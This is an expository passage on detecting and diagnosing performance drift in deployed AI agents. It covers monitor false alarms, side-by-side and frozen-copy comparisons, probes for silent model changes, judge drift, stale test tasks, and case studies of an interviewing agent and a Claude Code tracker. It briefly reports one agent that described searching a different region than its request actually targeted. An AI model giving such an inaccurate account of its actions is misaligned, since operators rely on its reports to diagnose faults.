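Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show what can happen when a program acts on alarms from a monitor whose assumptions have failed. They studied models that forecast series such as electricity use, road traffic and weather. A second program continually corrected the forecasts, and an e-process-style monitor tracked the size of that program's errors. When the monitor fired, the correcting program adapted faster and reduced its confidence in what it had learned.

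In a replay of five real data streams with three forecasting models and three versions of the monitoring system, all 135 runs produced at least one alarm, and some produced more than a thousand. If the guarantee had applied, at most about seven runs should have produced an alarm.

The real streams may have contained real changes, so these counts alone don't prove that the alarms were false. Han and Qu therefore ran two further tests. With independent artificial scores, the monitor fired in at most one of 60 runs, so the program worked as intended. With artificial data that had no drift but went through the whole system, it fired in all 60. The system's scores therefore broke the assumption behind the guarantee even without drift, although this test doesn't show which part of the system was responsible. Switching to e-detectors didn't help, because they raised alarms in all 135 real-data runs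 even at a threshold of 100,000.

The automatic response to alarms made the forecasts worse. During a brief disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept the response switched on, and one model's forecast error rose to 12 times its level without the monitoring system. The other two models' forecasts became so bad that a safety limit ended all six runs. Han and Qu traced these failures to the step that discarded confidence, and found that faster adaptation alone never caused one. The useful part of the system was a simple limit on how much a single extreme error could change the correction, and this limit needed no statistical guarantee.

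An agent's operator could create a similar loop. Suppose every alarm makes the clinic's harness add a warning about the booking system to the agent's memory. The warnings could make the agent transfer more patients to staff. The monitor would count those transfers as failures and raise more alarms, which would add more warnings. Han and Qu recommend testing the complete monitoring system on data without drift and publishing the number of alarms. They also point out that existing methods offer no response that does only limited harm when the alarm is wrong.

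### Confirming an alarm with fresh runs

The operator should check an alarm with new runs, because the runs that caused it are biased evidence. Even in a false alarm at the clinic, the runs since the CUSUM total last left zero will typically show a failure rate near 20%, since it takes about that rate for the total to reach the threshold. A test on those same runs would therefore seem to confirm almost every alarm.

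For a monitor designed to detect a rise in failure rate from 10% to 20%, 100 fresh runs are a reasonable check on an alarm. The operator could decide in advance to confirm the alarm if at least 16 of them fail. This happens 4% of the time if the true failure rate is still 10%, and 87% of the time if it has risen to 20%. The check therefore removes about 24 of every 25 false alarms and misses about one in eight real changes, which the monitor can detect again if it keeps running.

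This makes a more sensitive monitor practical. With a threshold of 3.5, the clinic would have a false alarm about every 1,000 runs but would detect the change after about 65 runs instead of 155. Confirmation would reduce false alarms to about one every 25,000 runs. At 20 scheduled runs a day, the lower threshold would detect the change more than four days sooner, and the operator can start the 100 extra runs as soon as the alarm sounds.

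The timing of the fresh runs also matters. If the operator does all 100 within the hour, a passing outage will make them fail too. It's better to do half immediately, to see whether the problem is still there, and spread the rest over the following days, to see whether it lasts. The operator should apply the 16-failure rule only after all 100 runs have finished, or use a sequential test that allows earlier checks.

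The fresh runs also have to include the kind of request that raised the alarm. If the production log shows more failed rescheduling, 100 runs of new bookings will miss the fault. Repeating only the failed requests would also mislead, because they include a larger share of hard requests than usual and would have a high failure rate even if nothing had changed. The operator should draw rescheduling tasks from the fixed test set and compare the results with the baseline for those tasks.

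While waiting for confirmation, the clinic can take measures that do little harm if the alarm is false. Xie suggests measures such as human review, a fallback and suspending a single feature. A receptionist could check the agent's rescheduled appointments for a few days. If the alarm concerns bookings under the wrong patient's name, it makes sense to suspend that function at once. Rewriting the prompts or clearing the agent's memory should wait, because either would change the agent and make the cause harder to find.

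If the fresh runs confirm the change and the operator accepts it, the monitor needs a new baseline. Xie notes that guarantees based on the old baseline may no longer hold. The operator should still keep the original baseline and periodically compare the agent with it. Otherwise, a series of small declines, each accepted in turn, could add up to a large one without causing another alarm.

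## Finding out whether the environment caused the change

Suppose fresh runs confirm that the clinic agent's success rate fell from 82% in March to 74% in June. The supplier's May update to the scheduling API is an obvious possible cause, but there may be others. Over the same months, the model's provider may have changed its servers, a colleague may have edited the agent's instructions, and a doctor who appears in four of the 50 test tasks may have left the clinic. Estimating when the fall happened helps only a little, because the range of plausible dates often includes several such events.

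To choose between the explanations, the operator needs *controls*, which are measurements that should change under one explanation and stay the same under others.

| Explanation | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The gap between live runs and runs on an old or frozen copy | Probes of the model, new scores for stored runs |
| Model service | Probes of the model, success on a frozen copy | Responses to API requests sent by a script |
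| Harness | The gap between the old and new harness on the same days | Probes of the model, responses to scripted requests |
| Judge | New scores for stored runs | Results that a program checks in the calendar |
| Users | The mix of requests in the production log | Success on the fixed test set |
| Stale test tasks | Results of a solution that used to work | Success on tasks that are still possible |

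The easiest control to run is a script that resends a few hundred of the baseline's requests to the API, without involving the model, and compares the responses with the saved ones. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (2026), which presents a shared library of tools for agents, also tests tools on their own, because evaluations often confuse a model's mistakes with a tool's failures. The requests should come from a log of the actual traffic rather than the agent's account of what it did, which can be wrong. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its request had been for Ashburn.

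If the responses differ, the API has changed. The script can't show whether the change affects the agent, because the agent may handle a renamed field that breaks the script.

### Running the old and new versions side by side

If the supplier still offers version 1 of the API, the best evidence comes from a side-by-side test where the harness randomly picks a version before each run and keeps everything else the same. Any change in the model, prompts or judge then affects both groups, so a difference between them comes from the API version or from chance.

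When both versions run on the same days, the day effects they share cancel, so 1,000 runs on each version give the clinic a standard error of 1.4 points. Comparing the five days before an update with the five days after it gives a standard error of 1.9. The reduction is smaller if the versions run on separate servers, because a slow day on one server may not affect the other.

Random order is safer than strict alternation, which can coincide with another regular event. If runs start every half hour and a backup slows the API at the start of each hour, alternation puts all the slow runs in one group. Each group also needs its own test calendar, or a booking through version 1 could take the slot that a version 2 run needs. The operator should check that version 1 is still the old system. A supplier may keep an old interface as a thin layer over the new software, in which case a fault in the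 new software affects both groups and the comparison won't show it.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on the same 201 tasks with original and altered sets of tools. The tools came from 123 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A language model created the altered sets by adding, removing or rewriting tools. With these sets, GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding or modifying tools lowered performance the most, while removing redundant ones had almost no effect.

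The alterations followed patterns that Liu and colleagues had found in real updates. Real old versions weren't an option because many no longer ran. In weekly checks, the share of remotely hosted servers that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. An operator who may need an old version later should save a working copy before anything goes wrong.

Even a controlled comparison can mislead if the intended change never reached the agent. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested agents that booked clinic appointments while a session's location changed. Before counting a failure against the agent, they checked that the location changed after the agent had seen the old one, and that the model received the intended screens. They also used a control in which an unrelated session changed. The right answer stayed the same in this control, so a drop in success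 would suggest a fault in the test.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the review page showed nothing extra, in two of 16 when it showed a reminder to check the original page, and in 15 of 16 when it showed the new location. The location changed in all three conditions, so these figures measure the effect of the extra information, not the effect of the location change. Without a record of what the model received, an operator couldn't tell whether the agent ignored the new location or never received it. The audit caught 25 of 39 deliberately corrupted records from an external set and missed the rest, while simple log checks caught only four.

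### Comparing the live environment with a frozen copy

If the old version is gone, the operator can use a *frozen copy*, which reproduces the environment as it was in March. It may be a working copy of the booking system with a saved database, or just a collection of recorded responses. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, points out that a live rerun and a frozen replay test different things, because only the live rerun includes changes in the tools' responses. Vispute and Kadam propose replaying recorded responses to see how a new model or prompt would have handled old cases. The clinic can use the same technique to check whether its model or harness has changed unintentionally.

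The agent runs on both the live system and the frozen copy in March, and again in June. A fault in the model service or the harness should lower both success rates, while a change in the API should lower only the live one. Suppose each of the four cells has 400 runs:

| | March | June | Fall | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live API | 82% | 74% | 8 points | 2.9 points | 2.7 |
| Frozen copy | 83% | 82% | 1 point | 2.7 points | 0.4 |
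| Difference between the falls | | | 7 points | 4.0 points | 1.8 |

Here z is the fall divided by its standard error, so the 5% threshold is 1.96. The live fall is significant, which shows that something changed, while the fall on the frozen copy is well within chance. The evidence that the environment caused the change is the difference between the two falls, which is not significant. Its 95% interval runs from −1 to 15 points, so the environment could have caused the whole live fall or none of it.

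Statisticians call this comparison a *difference in differences*. It combines the noise of four success rates instead of two, so it needs about twice as many runs per cell as a before-and-after test to detect an effect of the same size. Detecting a 7-point difference with 80% power would take about 1,000 runs in each of the four cells.

Rerunning the same tasks in every cell lowers the standard error. With a run variance of 0.10, 400 runs per cell would give a standard error of 3.2 points and a z of 2.2. However, the live API's day effects don't cancel, because the frozen copy lacks them. If each month's runs all took place on one day, a day effect of 2 points would raise the standard error to 4.2 and lower z to about 1.7. Spreading the runs over ten days in each month would raise z to 2.1. The operator has to choose one of these analyses before seeing the results.

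The method also assumes that a fault in the model or harness would lower both success rates by the same amount. This assumption is unlikely to hold if the frozen copy is much easier than the live system, because an agent that almost always succeeds on simple recorded cases may still do so after a change that hurts it on difficult ones.

### When the agent leaves the recording

Recorded responses cover only the requests that were recorded. Agents often make other requests, because the steps they take vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. In one of Khatchadourian's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 investigated each problem in a set of artificial financial records three times. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

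*Firefly* (2026) describes a tool simulator that looks up each request in a store of real responses. If the store has the identical request, the agent gets the recorded response. If it has only similar requests, a language model decides whether to reuse a recorded response, write a new one or return an error. About 79% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, also uses a model to fill gaps in its recorded responses. It reports that gaps are unavoidable even after extensive recording, because small variations in a request are enough to miss the stored version. It keeps the invented responses out of the main store of real ones.

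Unrecorded requests can bias the comparison. For example, a harmless model update might lead the agent to check two doctors' calendars instead of one. If this raises the share of runs with an unrecorded request from 5% to 15%, and all those runs fail, the success rate on the frozen copy falls from 83% to about 74%. If the API update lowers the live success rate by 8 points in the same period, the two drops look alike, and the operator would wrongly conclude that the API update had no effect. The operator should therefore count unrecorded requests per run and distrust the frozen result if the number has risen.

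Recorded responses also don't reflect the agent's actions. After the agent books the 9:30 slot, the recorded list still shows 9:30 as free. A working copy of the booking system avoids this problem and can respond to new requests, but the operator has to reset its database before every run and set its clock to March.

The operator should also check what a replay tool holds fixed. The clinic needs recorded tool responses and a live model, but *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a replay mode that reuses the model's recorded responses and sends the tool calls to the live environment. Eight of ten test replays failed to finish for this reason.

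### Undoing one change at a time

An operator who suspects a specific change can run a side-by-side test even after the old version is no longer available. Suppose the saved responses show that the API used to write dates as 2026-04-03 and now writes 03/04. A small program between the harness and the API can convert the new format back to the old one. The harness then sends a random half of the runs through this program.

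If 400 runs with the converter succeed 81% of the time and 400 without it succeed 74% of the time, the difference is 2.4 standard errors. This is stronger evidence than the four-cell comparison gave, from half as many runs, and the converter also provides a repair. The runs without the converter should pass through a program that forwards responses unaltered, in case the extra step itself affects the agent.

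If the converter makes no difference, some other change in the API may still be responsible. An operator who tries several converters has to correct for multiple tests, just as when testing several measures.

### Probing the model service

Testing with frozen copies takes hundreds of runs, but much cheaper probes can detect small changes in the model itself. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages. Hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve models) for more than four months flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of them.

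The method's developers measured its accuracy on models they had deliberately altered, often only slightly. Its AUC was 0.915, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one (guessing would give 0.5). At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two less accurate methods. The developers had no such accuracy check for the real services. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

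The suspected changes occurred at a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year, which gives an endpoint about a 19% chance of at least one change in any three months. Finding one between March and June is therefore weak evidence that it caused the clinic's fall. The rate varied widely. Models with published weights accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, and 19 OpenAI endpoints had none. Hourly probes can date a change to within about a day, which makes a coincidence easier to recognize.

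Only 23% of the endpoints that the developers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the model's output. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. At temperature 0, rounding differences then make the model return sometimes one token and sometimes the other. Even a slight change in the weights can make one token enough more likely that the model returns it every time.

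They find these prompts by sending each candidate three times and keeping those that produce more than one answer. For each later check, they send five of these prompts three times each and compare the answers with 50 earlier answers per prompt. A single prompt would be unreliable because, when two answers are equally likely, three responses will all match 25% of the time even if nothing has changed.

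This method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year with hourly checks. The next-best output-only method reached 0.61 at a similar cost. Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 real endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. In a larger survey, they found suitable prompts for up to 78% of 131 endpoints. The method fails when an API hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then invisible.

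A probe that finds nothing does not rule out a change in the model service. Both methods check only the first token of the reply to a very short prompt. A provider could, for example, make the model stop writing sooner without affecting that token. Some faults also affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A check with 15 requests would encounter such a fault two or three times on average, which might be too few to notice.

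A positive result doesn't prove harm either. The probes can often detect a single step of further training, but accuracy may not drop even after a much larger change, such as one form of compression that Kübler and colleagues tested. Neither probe can distinguish new weights from new serving software. To find out whether a model change affected bookings, the operator still needs runs on the frozen copy.

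### The harness and its memory

The harness should be the easiest possible cause to check because the operator controls it. Vispute and Kadam store the model, prompt and agent versions with every run, along with the passages from stored documents that entered the model's context. Those passages can change without any prompt edits if someone updates the documents. If the records differ between March and June, the operator can run the old and new harnesses side by side.

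Version numbers don't record changes to the agent's memory. To test whether those changes caused the decline, the operator can restore the March memory for a random half of the June runs. If those runs do better than the rest, the agent's later memory is the problem, and repairing the API won't help.

Two changes can also do more harm together than separately. Suppose the clinic installed a new harness in the same week as the API update, and the operator has a working copy of the old API to test all four combinations:

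| | Old API | New API |
|---|---|---|
| Old harness | 82% | 80% |
| New harness | 81% | 73% |

The new API lowers success by 2 points with the old harness and by 8 with the new one. With 400 runs per combination, the 6-point difference between these effects has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could be due to chance. If more runs confirmed the difference, neither change alone would explain the drop in success, and undoing either one would reverse most of the drop.

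### Has the judge changed?

If a program does the scoring, the operator can rule out a scoring change by running the current program on stored results and confirming that the scores match the original ones. If a model does the scoring, the simplest control is to have the current model rescore the earlier runs. If people do the scoring, each reviewer should score the same stored runs, since reviewers also differ from one another.

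Li builds this control into continuous monitoring. The method uses a fixed set of *anchors*, which are items that people have already scored. The judge regularly rescores a randomly chosen anchor while it works through new items. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a shift in the judge's scores for them has to come from the judge. One group of e-processes monitors the anchors and another monitors the new items. The verdict depends on which alarm comes first, but a *guard window* gives the anchors extra time:

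| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None | No change |
| Anchor alarm, either alone or no later than the end of the guard window | Judge |
| Alarm on new items, with no anchor alarm by the end of the guard window | System |

The window opens when the new items trigger an alarm. It is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new items, which may trigger an alarm before the anchors do. If the window is 300 items long and the new items trigger an alarm at item 700, the rule attributes the drop to the system only if the anchors trigger no alarm by item 1,000.

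Li tested the rule on simulated streams of 1,200 answers from two data sets, with 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new items. After a switch to stricter scoring instructions, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 streams on the first data set and all 120 on the second. (The paper's text gives 240 of 240 for the second, but its table lists 120.) In half of these streams, the answers had also become worse. The rule reports only the judge in such cases, so a "judge" verdict doesn't rule out a decline in the system's answers.

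When the judge stayed the same and only the answers got worse, the rule correctly attributed the change to the system in 41 of 60 streams in the first data set and 56 of 60 in the second. It wrongly attributed the change to the judge in two streams in each data set and missed it in the rest.

The rule fails badly if the anchors provide evidence too slowly. With 50 anchors, one rescoring for every 20 items and a 50-item window, it wrongly attributed a simulated judge change to the system in 48 of 60 streams on the first data set and 58 of 60 on the second. With the larger anchor set, more frequent rescoring and the same window, it made this mistake in no streams on the first data set and five on the second. This second setup cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every new item, because a cheaper judge did most of the scoring.

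Li assumes that the human scores remain a valid standard. If the clinic starts counting a booking without a confirmation message as a failure, the old scores no longer reflect its standard. The method also combines all topics, so it is less likely to detect a judge that has become stricter only about rescheduling.

Li compares the judge's current distance from the human scores with its distance at the start. The human scores cancel out of the average change, so an operator can detect the same change without them by comparing the judge's new and old scores for the same stored runs. But the operator does need human scores to decide whether the new judge is better.

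### Tasks that go stale

A fixed test set protects the comparison from a changing mix of patients, but its tasks can become impossible and its reference answers can go out of date. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) audited WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, and found more than 75 tasks with fixed dates. Many of those dates had passed, so those tasks could not be completed as written. In *WebFovea* (2026), the reference answers for 13 of 100 live-website tasks no longer matched the site or used a different definition, and 16 of the sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that 47% of the older tasks it examined were impossible or had outdated reference solutions.

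Researchers repair these sets in different ways. *RMSWeb* (2026) keeps 588 WebVoyager tasks and *Back to Basics* (2026) keeps 536. *RMSWeb* also runs all its models in the same period, because scores can drift as the websites change. Akkil and colleagues wrote a revised set of 535 tasks. OpenAI's Operator agent succeeded on this set 68.6% of the time, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported for WebVoyager. The tasks and the rules for success had changed too, so the difference is not evidence that either Operator or the web got worse.

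Akkil and colleagues replace fixed dates with formulas such as "20 days from today", which also keeps the number of months the agent has to click through from changing as time passes. For the clinic, "the third Tuesday from now" would be better, because a date 20 days ahead sometimes falls on a weekend. They also recommend running tests from one country, since many sites show different content in different places.

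Versioned websites allow a cleaner comparison. For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions based on different eras of web design. The 231 goals and the underlying data are the same in every version. People completed 97.1% of the tasks they tried in each version, so the designs did not make the tasks impossible.

An agent built on Qwen-3 VL 8B that worked from screenshots with numbered labels had a success rate between 2.6% and 21.4%, depending on the version of the website design. When the same model read the pages' HTML instead, the range was 20.4% to 27.8%. With roughly 300 runs per version, chance could produce a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of six equally difficult versions, so the 7.4-point gap with HTML is little evidence that the design mattered. How much a website redesign affects an agent can therefore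 depend on how its harness presents the page.

Saving a copy of the software doesn't always keep a task working. Terminal-Bench 2.0 kept the software installed on each task's machine unchanged, but tasks could still use the internet. Version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, including the nine whose external software or data had changed. Most of the agents tested scored higher afterwards, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. That gain reflects all 28 repairs, so it doesn't show how much drift alone had lowered the score.

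The best control for stale tasks is a *reference solution*, a script or set of steps that used to complete the task. If it still works, the task is still possible and the agent's failure is real. If it fails, a person should check whether the task is still possible, because a renamed button can break a script even when an agent could still complete the task. *WebFovea* also suggests saving a dated screenshot with each reference answer. The operator should check every task, not just the ones the agent now fails, and remove impossible tasks from both the earlier and later results.

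Suppose this check shows that the doctor in four of the clinic's 50 tasks left in May. If the agent always completed those tasks in March and never in June, they account for the whole fall from 82% to 74%. On the other 46 tasks, the success rate is 80.4% in both months. The frozen copy still lists the doctor, which would explain why the agent's success rate there hardly changed. The environment caused the fall, but the operator needs to repair the test set, not the API. The operator could usefully replace the four tasks with one in which a patient asks for the departed doctor and the agent has to offer someone else.

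## Two deployed agents monitored over months

Two deployed agents show how these methods work outside controlled experiments. One interviews job applicants, and the firm that runs it pays people to score a sample of the interviews. The other is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which an outside company tests every day.

### A job interviewer scored by people

The recruitment firm micro1 uses an agent called Zara to interview applicants by video. Zhang and Esposito studied Zara from March to August 2026, when it conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, usually about two weeks apart. They scored nine aspects of each interview, including latency, audio quality and the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito average the nine scores into an index, which they express in standard deviations of single-interview scores.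 The reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as video badly out of sync with the audio.

Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each later batch, and a third reviewer scored part of a single batch. The raw average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, so anyone looking only at that figure would conclude that five months of engineering had achieved nothing.

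The overlap between the reviewers makes it possible to tell a stricter reviewer from a worse agent. Within a batch, both reviewers scored the same agent, so a difference between their averages comes from the reviewers, as long as neither got harder interviews. Reviewer B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A's. Between batches, a change in reviewer A's scores comes from the agent or the interviews, as long as reviewer A's standards stayed the same. Zhang and Esposito combine the two comparisons in a regression with one term for each batch and one for each reviewer.

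The new reviewer's lower scores hid most of the improvement. From 9 May to 10 August, the raw average rose by 0.13. By 10 August, reviewer B was scoring 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%. Because reviewer B scored 0.79 lower, this reduced the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34. With that effect removed, the index rose by nearly 0.5. Over the whole period, after further smoothing, it rose by 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07.

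An operator who wants to know what to repair would need more than one correction per reviewer, because the gap between reviewers varied by category. Reviewer B scored latency 1.40 standard deviations lower than reviewer A did, but scored conversation structure only 0.13 lower and flagged fewer critical failures. The two reviewers disagreed most about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and agreed about events, such as whether the video froze.

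The method also assumes that the gap between the reviewers is constant, but it varied between 0.53 and 0.90 in the nine batches they shared, more than chance would explain. This matters little for the trend, because reviewer A's scores alone show a slightly steeper rise (0.124 a month, compared with 0.102 after adjustment). But if both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, the scores would have risen even if the agent had not improved. Zhang and Esposito assume that this didn't happen. Reviewer A could have tested this assumption by rescoring some of the March recordings in August, mixed in with new ones.

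Applicants' complaints provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers. From May to September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, and by 7% a month relative to the estimated number of interviews. Some kinds of applicants may be more inclined to complain than others, so the tickets support the direction of the change but not its size.

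### Estimating weekly movement

The adjusted scores still contain chance variation, because each batch is a small sample of interviews. Zhang and Esposito use a *local-level model* to separate this variation from real movement:

adjusted score of batch t = μ_t + sampling error

μ_(t+1) = μ_t + movement since batch t

Here μ_t is the agent's true level at batch t. The change in μ_t from one batch to the next has mean zero and variance q times the number of weeks between them. If q is zero, the level never changes and all differences between batches are sampling error.

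A simplified example shows how the data determine q. Suppose each batch has 200 recordings and a standard error of 0.06. If the agent never changed, two batches would typically differ by √(0.06² + 0.06²), or 0.085. If batches two weeks apart typically differ by 0.14, the excess variance is 0.14² − 0.085², or about 0.012. That is 0.006 per week, which corresponds to a weekly movement with a standard deviation of about 0.08.

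Zhang and Esposito instead choose the q that makes the whole series of batches most likely. Their estimate for the standard deviation of one week's movement is 0.075, with a 95% interval from 0.041 to 0.142. A constant level doesn't fit the data (p < 0.001). The model also produces a smoothed curve, in which the estimate for each batch also uses data from neighbouring batches. The slower the estimated movement, the more weight those neighbours get.

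### Changes missing from the deployment log

The firm released new code, prompts or models to the live agent three times. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches before each release with the two after it, and made the same comparison around the date when the model's vendor launched a version that the firm didn't use.

| Date | Event | Index | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | New voice model, rewritten speech component and prompt | +0.20 | +4.7 points |
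| 23 April | Vendor launches an unused version | +0.02 | +4.0 points |
| 16 July | Next voice model, shorter prompts | 0.00 | −0.8 points |
| 29 July | Timeout for reconnecting, question tracker | +0.12 | −0.7 points |

The April deployment may have improved the interviews in general while adding a new serious fault. The rise in critical failures around 23 April is not evidence about the vendor, because that comparison shares two batches with the one for 12 April. However, each comparison uses only four batches. The p-value for the April rise in the index is 0.008 if every recording is treated as independent and 0.29 if the batches are the units. Zhang and Esposito therefore compare only the sizes of these changes and do not claim that any of them is significant.

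To measure how much of the movement the deployments explain, they let the level jump freely across the three intervals that contain a deployment, so those intervals contribute nothing to the estimate of q. If deployments had caused most of the movement, the estimate should have dropped sharply. It rose from 0.075 to 0.086, so the index moved at least as much between deployments as across them.

Most of that unexplained movement was a single step in late May. The batches from 1 June onward scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the earlier ones, although the last deployment had been seven weeks before. When Zhang and Esposito also allowed for a jump in the level in late May, the estimate of q fell to zero. The agent may still have changed at other times, since the 95% interval includes a weekly movement of 0.151. They also chose late May for the jump because the step was there, which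 pushes the remaining estimate down.

The size and date of the step are also uncertain. Reviewer B's scores were closest to reviewer A's on 1 June, when they were 0.53 lower. The model still adds the usual 0.79 to reviewer B's scores, which make up half of the batch, so the batch's adjusted average is about 0.13 above reviewer A's own average. That could make the jump on that date look larger than it was.

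Zhang and Esposito give three possible explanations for the unlogged movement and say that their data can't separate them:

- The firm may have changed something outside its code repository, such as the configuration, the infrastructure or stored prompts.
- The vendor may have updated the model without changing its name.
- The interviews may have changed. Software jobs grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and from June fewer applicants came through referrals.

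Of these, only a change in infrastructure would be environment-induced drift. The change in applicants probably can't explain the whole rise, because the aspects that improved were the ones engineers had worked on. For example, the share of interviews with a fault in conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%.

Better records could have separated the three possible causes. Interviewing the same scripted applicants every fortnight would have kept the applicant mix constant. Probes of the model service could have revealed a vendor update, and daily copies of the full configuration would have shown any change the firm made itself.

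The recordings may also have caused errors. In August, an engineer noted that when an applicant lost the connection and rejoined, the system started a second recording that overwrote the first. A reviewer who watched the overwritten recording could have blamed the agent for a fault in the recording. Nobody knows how many of the critical failures arose this way.

The scoring form could miss problems as well. On a test version of the agent, a reviewer's overall rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 between May and June, while the index hardly moved. The nine aspects did not cover whatever the reviewer disliked. An operator who scores runs with a checklist should also keep an overall rating.

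### How often to test again

The weekly movement also determines how often it makes sense to evaluate the agent. Testing every week wastes money if the agent rarely changes, and testing once a year leaves the operator relying on old results. Zhang and Esposito derive a formula for the best interval from three quantities:

- c is the cost of one batch.
- q is the variance of the agent's movement per week.
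- κ is the weekly cost of being wrong. If the operator's estimate of the agent's level is off by x, the loss is κx² a week.

Suppose the operator evaluates the agent every h weeks. The batches cost c/h a week. After each batch, the variance of the operator's error grows by q a week, reaching qh just before the next one, so on average it adds qh/2. The total weekly cost that depends on h is

c/h + κqh/2

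A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, −c/h² + κq/2, is zero, which gives

h* = √(2c/(κq))

The formula leaves out the uncertainty that remains right after a batch. This is reasonable if the batches are large, because that uncertainty then hardly depends on the interval. Because of the square root, the best interval is only halved if the variance from changes in the agent grows four times as fast.

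Zhang and Esposito don't calculate h* for the interviewing agent because they don't know κ, but the formula can be solved for κ if we assume an interval. The firm paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 every two weeks. If that is the cost of a batch and the weekly movement is 0.086, a two-week interval is best when κ is about $243,000. An error of 0.2 standard deviations would then cost the firm roughly $9,700 a week. A manager can more easily judge whether that figure is plausible than choose an interval directly.

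Evaluation is useful only if somebody acts on the results. The firm received new findings about every two weeks but deployed changes only three times in five months. Zhang and Esposito suggest that the firm may have lacked repairs more than information, although the same pattern would appear if it bundled repairs into a few large releases.

### The five-week horizon

A related calculation shows how long an evaluation stays useful. Suppose the firm stops evaluating after the last batch and deploys nothing new. After s weeks, the variance of its estimate is P + qs, where P is the variance just after that batch. The estimate has lost most of its value when this uncertainty is as large as a change that matters, D. Solving P + qs = D² gives

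s = (D² − P)/q

Zhang and Esposito set D to 0.20, the change in the index around the April deployment. Their forecasts imply that P is about 0.003, and q is 0.086², or 0.0074. So (D² − P)/q is (0.04 − 0.003)/0.0074, or about five weeks.

The horizon is one week at the upper end of q's 95% interval and 21 weeks at the lower end. The range is this wide because fourteen batches are too few to estimate a variance well. An operator could reasonably conclude that results may be out of date within a few months, but not that five weeks is a general rule.

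The calculation also assumes that the agent moves a little every week, but most of its unexplained movement came in one step. If such steps happen about once in 19 weeks, the chance of at least one in any five weeks is about 23%. In that case, the old evaluation is usually still correct after five weeks but is occasionally wrong by a lot. One step is far too little evidence to estimate how often they occur. The practical advice is similar whether the agent moves gradually or in steps, because an operator with no log of the cause can only discover a step by testing again.

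### A public tracker for Claude Code

Unlike the firm behind Zara, which evaluated its own agent, users who began to suspect that Claude Code was getting worse had no comparable record. In September 2025, after weeks of complaints about its models, Anthropic published a postmortem. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic found three overlapping faults in the serving system. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted the output of several models, and the third was a compiler error that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

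In response, a company called MarginLab built a public tracker. Every day it runs Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, and publishes daily, weekly and monthly success rates. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* explains that the tracker uses the same command-line program as ordinary users, with no custom harness. The results therefore reflect the model, the serving system and whatever version of the harness Anthropic has released. This suits users who want to know if the product is getting worse, but it makes the cause of a drop in success rate harder to find.

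The tasks take place in stored copies of software projects, so the tracker provides little evidence of changes in the environments where people use Claude Code. A company whose internal database has changed would need its own test set.

### The January 2026 alert

In late January 2026, the tracker flagged a significant drop in the monthly success rate, from a baseline of 58% to 54% over 655 runs. The alert led to a long discussion on Hacker News, where many users said they had noticed the decline themselves.

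The fall of 4 points was too small to detect in a single day's results. With 50 runs and a success rate of 58%, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/50), or 7.0 points, so a day's success rate has to differ from the baseline by about 14 points to be significant. For the month, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46/655), or 1.9 points. The fall is just over twice that, with a p-value of 0.04.

That p-value is correct only if the true baseline was exactly 58%. One commenter objected that the tracker seemed to put an interval around one of the two rates and ignore the uncertainty in the other. If the 58% also came from a limited number of runs, the evidence is weaker:

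| Runs behind the baseline | Standard error of the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline known exactly | 1.9 points | 0.04 |
| 6,500 | 2.0 points | 0.05 |
| 655 | 2.7 points | 0.14 |
| 50 | 7.2 points | 0.58 |

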